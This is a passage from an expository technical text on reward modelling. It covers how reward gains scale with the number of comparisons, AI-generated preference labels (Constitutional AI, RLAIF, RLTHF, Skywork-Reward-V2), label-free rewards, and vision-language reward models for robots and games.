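Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a simulated judge of 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and had a small language model write 600 answers to each, which made 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the judge's choices. They had each reward model choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts and recorded the highest true reward it reached across the different numbers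 of answers.

With the smallest reward model and no noise in the labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation among ten training runs, and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The two curves fit almost equally well because they have almost the same shape over this range. The table shows how much of its total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each curve has completed at 13,400, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. I added the last two curves, which level off, for comparison; they were not among the four the researchers fitted.

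| Curve | Share of the rise completed by 13,400 comparisons | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 4% | 57.1% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 17% | 80.3% |
| $\log M$ | 50% | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 54% | 99.2% |
| $1 - M^{-0.1}$ | 58% | not fitted |
| $1 - M^{-0.5}$ | 83% | not fitted |

The results rule out steady growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the two larger reward models with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ also fitted better than $\log M$, and the difference was statistically significant. Growth was similarly slow with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones, but $\log M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did (95.4% against 95.1%). Stiennon and colleagues also saw accuracy grow steadily with $\log M$, with each doubling of $M$ adding 1.1 points.

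All four fitted curves grow without limit, but the classical theory predicts a curve that levels off, because further comparisons add no information once the labels have determined all $d$ weights. With these data, a curve that levels off as slowly as $1 - M^{-0.1}$ would be hard to distinguish from $\sqrt{\log M}$.

The good fit is also weaker evidence for the proof than for the shape of the curve. In the proof, a label gives no information about answers that nobody compared, but every answer in the test was new, so the reward models could succeed only by generalizing. The fitted curves also include a constant term, so the fourth-power rule applies to the part of the gain that grows and not necessarily to the whole gain.

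The number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons grew, so the test can't separate their effects. Since Hou and colleagues gained more from adding problems than from adding solutions, 300,000 comparisons spread over more prompts might have done better. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges, and with policies trained by reinforcement learning, to future work.

### Large savings on a flat curve

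A flat curve makes large savings in comparisons easier to achieve, such as the thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for a million comparisons. Under the square-root-log law, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the gain by 11%, and going from a million to a billion raises it by 22%. An algorithm that gains 11% more than another from 20,000 comparisons therefore matches what the other would gain from 200,000, a tenfold saving.

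The two formulas also describe different quantities. Aouad and colleagues measure reward, which has no upper limit, while Asghari and colleagues measure win rate, which can't exceed 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that trails by a large margin $g$ wins with a probability of about $e^{-g}$. If losses shrink as $n^{-b}$, as in the curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted, the margin grows as $b \log n$. The difference between the formulas is then the difference between $\log n$ and $\sqrt{\log n}$, which were barely distinguishable in the test with the smallest reward model. This conversion works for a single prompt but is approximate for an average over many.

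The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues. It assumes someone picks the pairs without any information about the rewards, but their algorithm uses earlier choices to pick the next pairs and to improve the policy that writes the answers. Their penalty also ties the policy to a running average of its own recent versions rather than to the starting model, so its total divergence from that model can keep growing.

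Choosing each comparison based on earlier results can reduce the number needed by a factor that grows with the number of answers. If the judge never errs, a knockout tournament finds the best of 100 answers in 99 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 4,950, or 50 times as many. For 10,000 answers, the tournament takes 9,999 comparisons and comparing every pair takes about 50 million, or 5,000 times as many. However, the best of 10,000 answers is only about one and a half times as far above the average as the best of 100.

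## Labels from models instead of people

If accuracy rises by only about a point each time the number of comparisons doubles, further gains soon take more human time than a developer can afford. A language model can judge the same pairs for a few cents each. In this approach, called AI feedback, a model replaces the human judges and the rest of the training can stay the same.

### How a model's choice becomes a label

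At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used AI feedback to make an assistant less harmful. They first had a language model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained the assistant on the rewritten versions. They then produced comparisons as follows:

1. The assistant writes two answers to a prompt that is meant to provoke a harmful one.
2. The software picks one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
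3. A second language model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B).
4. The software takes the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "(A)" and "(B)" and rescales them to add up to one. These are the label.
5. The reward model trains on the labels with the usual comparison loss.

Suppose the feedback model gives 30% to (A), 10% to (B) and the rest to other text. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives the label (0.75, 0.25), and the loss is lowest when the reward model scores answer A higher by log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1 points. A person's click would give (1, 0), which pushes the two scores apart without limit. The softer label therefore also indicates how much better one answer is. This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, so that choices with 75% confidence are right about 75%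 of the time. Bai and colleagues found that they roughly were, and that soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

In another variant, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. This caps the target gap between the two answers' reward scores at about 0.4 points.

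The method replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model trained on 182,831 comparisons from the feedback model and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the labels.

At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. The test was somewhat unfair to the human labels, because Anthropic had collected them under instructions that led crowdworkers to reward evasive refusals. In the final test, it asked crowdworkers to prefer refusals that explained the problem. With AI feedback, developers who change their minds about what they want can rewrite a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of labels again.

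Too much training against the reward model still caused problems. The assistant became harsh, or responded to most harmful prompts by telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading examples.

### Human and model labels on the same pairs

Constitutional AI did not test human against model labels directly. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so on three tasks. For each task, they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels for the same pairs from PaLM 2, a large language model. They then trained a policy with each and asked people to judge the results:

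| Task | Policy trained with human labels | Policy trained with model labels | Accuracy of the two reward models on new human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Preferred to the starting model 73% of the time | 71% | 79.3% and 74.2% |
| Helpful conversation | Preferred to the starting model 64% of the time | 63% | 76.0% and 67.8% |
| Harmless conversation | 76% of answers harmless | 88% | 72.1% and 69.7% |

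The first two differences between the policies are within the margin of error, and people who compared the two directly had no clear preference. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Correcting for length reduced their win rates to 61% and 59%, but left them about equal.

Policies trained with model labels did as well as those trained with human labels, even though model labels made the reward models 2 to 8 points worse at predicting people's choices. Some of that gap is expected, because the human training labels came from the same source as the test labels. A reward model's accuracy was also a poor guide to how good the final policy was. When Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 simpler instructions for judging summaries, its labels produced a more accurate reward model (77.9%) but a worse policy.

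They also report that PaLM 2 agreed with people about summaries 78% of the time, while people agree with one another 73 to 77% of the time. The comparison favors the model because the test included only pairs where the human judge was highly confident.

Lee and colleagues estimate that a model label costs 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, so labelling their 92,000 pairs of summaries would cost about $5,500 with a model instead of $62,000 with people. But adding model labels to the full set of human labels brought no improvement.

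A variant of the method does without a reward model and instead has a language model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. When both methods used the same small language model as the judge, people preferred the variant's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model. A reward model's training data goes out of date as the policy changes, while the judge can score whatever the policy currently writes.

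### When cheap labels are good enough

The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes AI feedback as replacing the chance that a person prefers an answer with the chance that a model does. Collecting many labels averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove consistent differences between the model's preferences and people's.

The square-root rule gives a rough idea of when this matters. Suppose a budget buys $n$ human labels, leaving an error of $\sqrt{d/n}$. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the same money buys about 11 times as many model labels. If the model's consistent bias adds an error of $b$, model labels are the better purchase when

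$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{11n}} + b < \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \quad\text{or}\quad b < 0.7\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The right-hand side shrinks as the budget grows, so model labels should be better for small budgets and human labels for large ones. The calculation assumes that human labels are unbiased, which they aren't, and it compares only labeling everything with a model and labeling everything with people. Developers can also ask people to check the labels a model is most likely to get wrong.

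### Sending people the likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find those labels. First, GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task and the criteria. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. For each pair, the software calculates

$$\Delta = \hat r(\text{answer labelled better}) - \hat r(\text{answer labelled worse})$$

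The reward model mainly learns patterns that hold across many labels. If $\Delta$ is large, the label fits those patterns and is probably right. If $\Delta$ is close to zero or negative, the reward model either learned no clear pattern or learned one that contradicts the label.

The software then sorts the pairs by $\Delta$ and looks for two bends in the resulting curve. Labels before the first bend are mostly reliable, and those after the second contain many errors. If the first bend is at +2, for example, the software automatically reverses labels with $\Delta$ below −2, and people label pairs starting at −2. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on GPT-4o's more reliable labels. The process repeats for several rounds on a quarter of the data, and the final reward model labels the rest.

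On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people checked 6% of the pairs, or about 9,700. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they checked 7%, or about 6,500. Checking the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave much smaller gains.

Human labels were necessary for a large gain in accuracy, but not sufficient. In a test that started with labels from a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, accuracy on conversations rose from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. Without human labels, it reached only 75.7%. With human labels but without repeated rounds and the removal of doubtful pairs, it reached 75.8%, so the errors left in the data had outweighed the corrections.

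Xu and colleagues also trained policies on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the starting model:

| Labels used for training | Win rate on conversations | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs checked | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

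The correction in the fourth row makes the reported saving hard to interpret. Nobody labelled anything new for this experiment. When RLTHF called for a human label, the software took one from the existing dataset, where the researchers had already changed many of the labels. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, 25% for conversations and 20% for summaries. The simulated annotator was therefore in effect another reward model, trained on the full set of human labels. Real annotators would make more mistakes, especially on the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends them. The result is good evidence that the method finds GPT-4o's errors efficiently, but weaker evidence that 6 or 7% of the usual human effort would be enough.

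The method would also miss a mistake that GPT-4o made throughout the dataset, because the reward model would learn it as a pattern and the faulty labels would get a high $\Delta$. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the labels that look most reliable, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. That should be enough to catch a gross misunderstanding of the task but not a slight preference for, say, confident wording.

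### Human labels as examples for the model

RLTHF uses human labels to correct a model's labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also uses human labels to show models how to judge. Its 40 million preference pairs, gathered from more than 40 public sources, were too many for people to check.

In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs in eight rounds, people carefully checked a small "gold" set, and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. The reward model trained on silver labels and took its tests on gold ones. Its mistakes determined which pairs the language models labelled next. For each gold pair, the software retrieved $k$ similar unchecked pairs, where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct answer:

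$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Eight new pairs were added for each human-labelled ("gold") pair that the reward model got wrong, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs, using instructions that included similar gold pairs and their human verdicts. Each label was decided by the votes of several models.

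The second stage involved no people. If a pair's existing label agreed with the reward model, the software could keep it without further checks. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again, using gold examples as guides. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, also filtered the pairs. The process left 26 million pairs.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8% on seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding some of the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the smaller model's average to 88.6%, so many of the discarded pairs had evidently been mislabeled.

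In an earlier version of the project, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than training on the small dataset the researchers had started with, but a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open model. If the errors in the uncurated labels had been random, 12 million pairs should still have helped. It seems more likely that many errors followed consistent patterns, or that the labels from the 40 sources followed conflicting standards.

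Liu and colleagues also measured how much each kind of checking improved a reward model in the first round:

| Who checked the added pairs | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | +0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and answers | +0.4 |
| People who also had model-written notes on what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
| People who had the notes, search engines and other AI tools | +3.2 |

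Gold examples made the language models' checking 0.9 points more useful. Surprisingly, unaided people were only slightly better than models. Most of the benefit came from giving people a way to check answers, which presumably also made each judgement slower and more expensive.

### Rewards without labels

Some methods use no preference labels. A simple one is to ask a model the same question many times and reward the most common answer. Another is to reward answers the model is confident about. Both can reinforce mistakes that the model makes consistently, and the first also requires answers that software can compare with each other, such as numbers.

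Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, avoid judging a model by its own opinion. They use a second language model, the verifier, and reward the policy for text that the verifier finds likely. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier, $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. In one of their examples, a thoughtful answer had an average reward of −0.6 per token, corresponding to a typical probability of 55%. An empty one that merely repeated itself averaged −3.4, or 3%.

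With this reward, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters beat its untrained version 71% of the time, according to two model judges. In a separate set of runs, even a verifier with random weights led to a 56% win rate, so some of the improvement did not come from the verifier's knowledge. But every trained verifier did better than the random one, and more capable verifiers generally gave better results.

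The researchers say the method matches training on preference labels with DPO. Against a third model, the two policies won 36.2% and 37.6% of the time. But when compared directly, the label-free policy won only 44% of the time.

The weakness of the method is visible in the formula. For a whole answer, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi) - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

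The first term is highest when the policy $\pi$ matches the verifier exactly. The second is highest when the policy's entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is zero, which means it always gives the same answer. With enough optimization and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy would therefore produce only the verifier's most likely answer. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such collapse, but they tested only small models and did not train them for long. The reward also measures familiarity rather than truth, so a widespread misconception may score well and a correct but unusual answer may score badly.

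Reward models can also be trained on ordinary documents. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split web pages into a beginning and an ending. They treat the real ending as the better answer and endings from other pages as worse ones. They report that training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text steadily improved scores on two general tests of reward models. But an ending from another page is usually wrong because it is off topic, so these pairs probably teach little about telling a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one.

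For reasoning tasks, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) turns a judge model's probabilities into scores for individual steps, without using labels for the steps or the final answers. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a video reward model trained without human labels beat one trained with them on one test and did worse on three.

### Does the judge pass on its biases?

The main objection to all these methods is that a reward model trained on another model's judgements also learns that model's biases. Lee and colleagues warn that training could amplify these biases, and recommend trained human experts as the standard for fields such as medicine and law.

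"RLAIF vs. RLHF" reports that its AI judge was biased by the order in which it saw two summaries. When the researchers swapped the order, the largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, usually the first. The smallest version did so in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. The researchers dealt with this by asking in both orders and averaging the results. That works because the bias is known and easy to reverse, which isn't true of a preference for a certain tone or political outlook.

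Yet the people in these experiments had biases too. Crowdworkers rewarded evasive refusals, and the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details in summaries where the policy trained on model labels did not, although a small follow-up test found no significant difference. Model labels also don't always make a reward model more superficial. On a test's hardest pairs, where style is most misleading, the Skywork model was right 86.5% of the time, versus 54.0% for the previous best open model. Most of Skywork's training labels were never checked by a person, but human examples guided the labeling process.

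A model judge can also be more accurate than the available people. Wen and colleagues asked five people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right 60% of the time. A model trained on labels it had produced itself reached 80%, as accurate as one trained on the correct answers.

Pretraining had supplied the relevant knowledge for that task, but it could not supply knowledge of the researchers' invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The same problem arises with a company's house style or a new safety policy that nobody has described to the judge. A written principle may be enough when people can put the preference into words, but if they can only recognise what they want when they see it, a person still has to judge examples.

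### Where the human input went

People contributed to all these methods, though often not through the labels that trained the reward model:

| Method | From models | From people |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness | 16 principles, 42,496 harmful prompts, 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness and about 18,000 comparisons for testing |
| Lee and colleagues' comparison | All labels for one of the two reward models | 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs per task for testing the judge's instructions, and about 18,000 ratings for testing policies |
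| RLTHF | First labels for every pair | Judging criteria and existing labels for 6 to 7% of pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Labels and filtering for millions of pairs | A checked set of examples, extended over eight rounds |
| Cross-model entropy | A reward for every token | Nothing new except the prompts and the design |

The prompts in the last row came from an existing dataset. A method that trains on no preference labels may still use some for design choices. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used labelled data only to choose which layer of a network to read for an image-based reward model, and that choice made a difference of 5.8 points.

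The models that supplied the labels had also learned from people before these experiments began. PaLM 2 and the main cross-model verifier had both been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. In the Constitutional AI experiments where the feedback model reasoned in writing, that model had already learned from human comparisons of helpfulness. The experiments with the least human feedback were those in which Wen and colleagues used models trained only to predict the next word. Those models had seen no preference labels collected for the purpose, but they had learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

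*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes between providing a human judgement for every task and reusing human judgements across many. Automatic scoring alone doesn't allow this reuse, because each new task may still need its own reference answer or test. A general judge does reuse earlier judgements, and its cost per label looks small because the cost of training it is spread over every label it gives. Software can sometimes reuse human writing directly. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a project that turned questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice tests that need no further annotation.

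In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. The earlier one was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind them, which Anthropic hopes will help Claude apply them sensibly in new situations. Anthropic said it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers, for training future versions. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how many human comparisons it still collects.

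Even the principles are no longer written only by people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because its authors expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts it has learned from human text. They also warn that Claude's behaviour may not match the document and promise to report where it doesn't, which requires someone to keep checking.

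Models now also do much of that checking. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers first used model judges to label preferences, then to evaluate finished models and score answers against rubrics. Bai and colleagues in 2022 and Lee and colleagues in 2023 still had people judge the final policies. Xu and colleagues used Claude to test policies trained on GPT-4o's labels, partly so that GPT-4o would not grade answers shaped by its own preferences. This helps only with biases that the two models do not share. If both rate the same kind of plausible mistake highly, it will be counted as an improvement until a person checks the answers.

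## Pretrained models as judges in games and robotics

A model trained only on text can judge a summary, but it can't use images to check whether a robot has closed a drawer. A vision-language model can, because it is trained on images as well as text. If such a model can already recognize a closed drawer, a developer might only have to name the task, instead of collecting the 700 comparisons per robot task or 5,500 per Atari game that people supplied in 2017.

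### Scoring pictures against a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training makes the lists similar when the caption fits the picture. The developer describes the goal in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward for a state $s$ is then the cosine of the angle between the list $g$ for the sentence and the list $v(s)$ for a picture of that state:

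$$R(s) = \frac{g \cdot v(s)}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert v(s) \rVert}$$

This method requires no human labels and no reward model training. The researchers tested it on eight poses with a simulated humanoid, and one of them judged 100 attempts at each. The humanoid always succeeded at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because its feet are round. Crossed arms and hands on hips both look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish them from it.

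Making the pictures suitable for CLIP took some human work. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and moving the camera raised it to 100%. The robot knelt only with the largest public CLIP model; three smaller ones had a success rate of zero.

Scoring single pictures doesn't work for tasks defined by movement. A picture of an upside-down robot could show a backflip or a fall, so scoring single pictures could not have replaced the 900 human comparisons used to teach a robot to backflip in 2017.

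### Asking which picture is closer to the goal

Similarity scores are often noisy, as *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) notes, and they depend heavily on how the developer words the task. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) returned to comparisons in *RL-VLM-F*. Their method shows a vision-language model two pictures of the agent's behaviour and asks it to describe how well each achieves the goal. It then asks the model to choose the first picture, the second or neither, based on that description. It discards pairs without a winner and uses the others to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The rest of the method follows PEBBLE.

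The model's choices were right more often than wrong in all seven simulated tasks, especially when the pictures differed a lot. Agents trained on these choices did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons from the benchmark's own reward in every task except folding a cloth. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark's reward includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary.

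Comparisons seem to be more useful than scores, whether they come from models or people. When Wang and colleagues asked a vision-language model for a score between 0 and 1 instead of a comparison, agents did worse in every task. In the drawer-opening task, the vision-language model probably gave most pictures a zero, and the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere. Agents trained with CLIP scores solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole.

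The method saves human time, but it still uses many labels. It allowed up to 20,000 labels for each of the three robot-arm tasks, which would take a person 17 to 28 hours at the contractors' pace in 2017. It may need so many partly because it compares single pictures. Christiano and colleagues had found that single frames required many more comparisons than clips. For the cloth task, a usage quota on GPT-4V limited the researchers to 500 labels.

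The researchers still had to prepare the arm tasks. They moved the camera to show the object clearly, started the gripper close to it, and made the robot transparent so that the model would respond mainly to the object. Starting the gripper close to the object also makes exploration easier than in the standard versions of these tasks.

### Having a language model write the reward

In 2017, writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write reward functions. Given the simulator's source code and a description of the task, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a policy on each one that runs and measures how well the policy does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best function, with a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. Five rounds in each of five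 separate searches produce 400 candidates per task.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by experts in 24 of 29 simulated tasks. The five tasks where they did worse were all among the 20 for a pair of robot hands. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen, after practising how to turn it to random positions.

Eureka's search depends on a measure of success, which people had already written for every benchmark task. Eureka can therefore use something like the score that Christiano and colleagues hid from their agents. It is useful when a score records only whether the agent succeeded, because GPT-4 can add rewards for intermediate steps, but someone still has to define success.

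If no such measure exists, a person can watch the trained policy and write comments for GPT-4. Ma and colleagues tried this with a running humanoid. Most of the 20 people who compared the new runner with Eureka's original preferred the new one, although it ran a bit slower. Written comments can carry much more information than a choice between two clips, but each revision requires training another policy before the person can see its effect.

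### Launch pads in a modern game

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao et al., 2024) used the training steps of a chat model to train an agent in Bleeding Edge, a 3D team game from 2020. The agent sees the screen and operates a gamepad. It has to run to a specified launch pad, one of three, which takes about ten seconds.

1. The agent learns to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play. It then reaches one of the pads 56% of the time.
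2. It imitates 300 selected runs, 100 to each pad, which raises this to 89%.
3. It makes 1,000 new runs, and a program ranks them. Runs to the chosen pad come first, then runs to other pads, then failures, with faster runs ahead of slower ones in each group.
4. A reward model built on the agent's own network learns from 100 to 500,000 comparisons taken from this ranking.
5. The agent makes 9,600 more runs, about a day of play, and learns from the reward model's scores.

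A program, not a person, made all of these comparisons, and it never made a mistake. The 500,000 comparisons are just every pair among the 1,000 runs, and a sorting program could recover the whole ranking from fewer than 9,000. The smallest set, 100 comparisons, covers the pairs among about 15 runs, and a reward model trained on it ordered about 90% of new pairs correctly.

The agent's earlier training helped the reward model. When Jelley and colleagues replaced the agent's representation of the screen with a random one, accuracy was lower for every number of comparisons. For the right-hand pad, accuracy fell to about 20% as comparisons were added. They suggest that this reward model had learned to prefer short runs from the starting point where most successful runs began.

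With the agent's own representation, every reward model was good enough to train the agent to reach the left-hand pad consistently. For the right-hand pad, the success rate rose to only about 40%. Just 1% of the earlier runs that reached this pad had started on the right, so from there the agent almost never did anything the reward model could reinforce. The researchers then added a step before the final training, in which the agent imitated the 20% of its earlier runs with the highest predicted reward. In the final test, with the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons, the agent reached the right-hand pad nearly every time. The problem had been exploration, as in Enduro in 2017, and more labels alone would not have solved it.

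### Reward models for any robot task

By 2025, researchers were training reward models to score any robot task that a person can describe in words. Large collections of robot videos mostly show successes, but a reward model also has to recognise failure. Several projects therefore create examples of failure from recordings of successes.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, play part of a video backwards, so a robot that has just picked up a cup seems to drop it. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, create artificial failures by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. Without these artificial failures, their smaller model's average error on a five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

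For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many real failures. Their model estimates how far a task has progressed and learns to pick the better of two recordings. Software generates these comparisons, for example by ranking a successful recording above a failed one, so the comparisons need no new human labels.

These models can judge unfamiliar tasks fairly well. Lee and colleagues trained on 45,072 scored examples and tested on 2,831 others with different task descriptions and human-checked scores. Their larger model was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 without this training, so newer general-purpose models may already do better. Liang and colleagues tested whether their model, Robometer, ranked successful attempts above partial ones and partial ones above failures in recordings from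 new scenes. On a scale from −1 to 1, Robometer scored 0.64, which corresponds to ordering 82% of pairs correctly if there are no ties. RoboReward's models scored about 0.5.

Both comparisons and pretraining mattered for Robometer. Training only on progress gave a score of 0.31, adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. A smaller network that wasn't built on a pretrained vision-language model scored 0.01 with the same recordings, about the same as guessing.

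All three projects also used their reward models to train real robots:

| Task | Source of the reward | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with two arms, on average | ReWiND | 12% | 68% |
| Putting a toy monkey on a towel | A person | 5% | 75% |
| | RoboReward | 5% | 50% |
| | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 5% | 10% |
| Opening a drawer | A person | 10% | 90% |
| | RoboReward | 10% | 80% |
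| | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| A task with one stage | Robometer | 20% | 85% |
| | RoboReward | 20% | 55% |
| A task with two stages | Robometer | 20% | 70% |
| | RoboReward | 20% | 20% |

A human judge gave the best results in both tasks that used one, but with 20 trials per result, the lead over RoboReward was only five successes in one task and two in the other. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so the judge had to label at least 86 attempts as successes or failures. If most attempts ran to the limit, the total was around a hundred, far fewer judgements than a robot task took in 2017, probably because the policy had already learned from demonstrations how to move. A reward model saves little time in that case, because someone has to be there anyway to reset the task.

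None of the three methods needs a demonstration of each new task, but their other requirements differ. ReWiND learns from about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 other tasks in the same setting. Without those demonstrations, it was poor at telling failures from successes. It also needs a person to signal success during training. Robometer detects success itself, so people only have to reset the scene, but it still benefits from local data. Further training on a separate collection of robot failures raised its ranking score on that collection from 0.44 to 0.80.

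### Human input per task, then and now

| Method | New human input per task | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 comparisons | None |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 comparisons | None |
| Rocamonde and colleagues | One sentence | Captioned pictures, adjusted colours and camera |
| Wang and colleagues | One sentence | The vision-language model's training data, adjusted scenes |
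| Ma and colleagues | A description and a measure of success | The simulator's code, GPT-4's training data |
| Jelley and colleagues | A rule for ranking runs | 9,875 hours of play, 300 selected runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | One sentence and a success signal | Demonstrations of 15 to 20 tasks, about 356,000 other robot recordings |
| Lee and colleagues | One sentence | 45,072 scored examples, some with human scores |
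| Liang and colleagues | One sentence | Over a million recordings |

For short, visible tasks, pretraining has largely eliminated the need for task-specific human labels, as the middle column suggests. But the comparison with 2017 overstates the newer methods' advantage, because the 2017 agents started with random weights, while the real robots started with policies that could sometimes do the task. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward model didn't help a policy that confidently did the wrong thing.

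The amounts in the right-hand column can also be very large. The recorded play used for the Bleeding Edge agent is about 2,000 times as long as the five hours people spent judging an Atari game, although the players were playing for fun and one recording can be used for many tasks. The agent's task, running to a launch pad, is also much smaller than playing a whole game of Qbert or Seaquest.

Less of this research covers Atari. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes one method, VIPER, that has worked on Atari without the game's score. VIPER rewards an agent when a video-prediction model assigns a high probability to what happens on the screen, and adds a bonus for variety. This presumably requires videos of good play, so it still relies on human or expert effort from elsewhere.

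A person can usually see within seconds whether a robot has opened a drawer or knelt down. Longer tasks are harder to judge, even for the newest reward models. Lee and colleagues leave multi-stage tasks to future work, and in Robometer's two-stage test, another vision-language model first split the task into parts that Robometer could score separately.

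## Tasks that are expensive to judge

Reading a novel to judge a summary of it takes over twelve hours, about ten thousand times as long as comparing two clips of a robot. Developers want language models to summarise books, review code, answer medical questions and do research. For work like this, the effort each judgement takes can matter more than the number of judgements.

### The price of 5,000 judgements

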